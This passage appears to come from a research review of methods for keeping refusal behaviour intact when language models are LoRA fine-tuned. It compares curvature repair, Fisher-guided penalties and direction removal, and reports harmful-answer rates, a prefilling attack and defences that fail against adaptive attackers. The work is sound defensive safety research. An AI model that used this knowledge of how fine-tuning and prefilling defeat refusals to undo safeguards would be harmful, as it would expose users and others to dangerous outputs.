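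They approximate *H*⁻¹ from about ten recorded steps and restrict the repair to the LoRA weights. About a third of those steps use harmful text, so the curvature doesn't reflect the task alone. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers to 382 test prompts. SaLoRA is a competing method that protects safety during fine-tuning.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | SaLoRA | Curvature repair |
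|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 25.5 | 8.1 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.0 | 24.7 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 21.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The repair only slightly increased loss on the new task, Dolly, from 1.2 to 1.3 for Llama 3.1 and from 1.2 to 1.4 for Qwen. Both losses remained far below their values before fine-tuning. The repair was less effective when an attacker supplied the first four tokens of a compliant answer. In that case, the attack success rate for Llama 3.1 was 63.0%, compared with 78.4% without the repair and 47.4% for the original model.

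These effects are large, but they don't isolate the role of curvature. The most useful control would be an ordinary gradient step with the same 50 harmful examples and the same limit on task loss. Bach and colleagues compare their method with a first-order one only by plotting the paths the two take, and they don't report harmful-answer rates for that comparison. At the higher learning rate, the first-order path swings wildly, which suggests that curvature helps with stability, but the plots don't show how well a tuned first-order method would restore refusal.

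The repair also shrinks the LoRA weights at every step, which moves the model back toward its state before fine-tuning. LoRA's change to each weight matrix is the product of two smaller matrices, so if both shrink by 10%, the change shrinks by 19%. Some of the recovered refusals could come from this shrinkage alone.

Their measure of preserved safety structure doesn't explain the repair either. It is the correlation between a model's losses on different harmful examples and the original model's losses on them. The repair changed Qwen's behavior but barely changed this correlation, which was 0.994 after fine-tuning, when a quarter of the answers were harmful, and 0.996 after the repair.

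### A penalty on the wrong stiff directions

*Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization* (Das, Borah and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to prevent the damage during LoRA fine-tuning. The method splits each update into a part along the stiffest Fisher directions, which the paper calls alignment-critical, and a remainder for learning the task. It penalizes the first part according to its curvature, penalizes the remainder separately, and discourages overlap between the two.

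But they compute the Fisher matrix from the task loss, not from harmful prompts. In the earlier two-weight example, where ordinary data constrain *u* and harmful prompts constrain *v*, their method would protect *u* and leave *v* free to change. The method can still help if the stiffest directions for the task also matter for refusal, which the evidence on shared subspaces makes plausible.

To check this, Das and colleagues projected updates onto the Fisher directions and found that even small components along the stiffest ones noticeably reduced refusals. This supports the choice of directions only if equally large components along other directions do less harm. Their full method reduced the loss of safety by up to 50% in a Llama 3 model. They also added the penalties one at a time, but the published comparison is of accuracy on language tasks, so we can't tell from it which penalty protected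 refusal. Since the penalties together cover the whole update, the method may have preserved safety simply by making the weights move less.

### Whether a smaller update would do as well

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) compares removing specific directions from a harmful update with shrinking the whole update by a matching amount, a control that these protection methods need. Two successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B had cut refusal from 96% to between 2 and 6%, and removing the top two components of the harmful LoRA updates brought it back to between 72 and 94%. But against attackers who had adapted to this defense, shrinking the whole update restored refusal just as well, so the recovery didn't show that the choice of directions mattered. Removal also worked better for some lengths of training than others, with refusal afterward ranging from 34% to 85%.

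The size of a change isn't a reliable predictor by itself either. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) studied guard models, which screen requests for harmful content. Fine-tuning moved WildGuard's activations less than those of the other models, but WildGuard's refusal rate still fell from 35% to 5%. The comparison is rough because distances in different models may not be on the same scale, and it covers activations rather than weights.

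To test stiffness fairly, researchers could fine-tune one model separately on many benign data sets and rescale the updates to the same length. They could then measure how much each update overlaps with the stiff directions on harmful prompts and count the refusals that remain. Next, they could remove the overlapping part from each update, rescale the rest to the same length, and count again. If the overlap causes the damage, removing it should bring back more refusals than removing an equally large part in a random direction.
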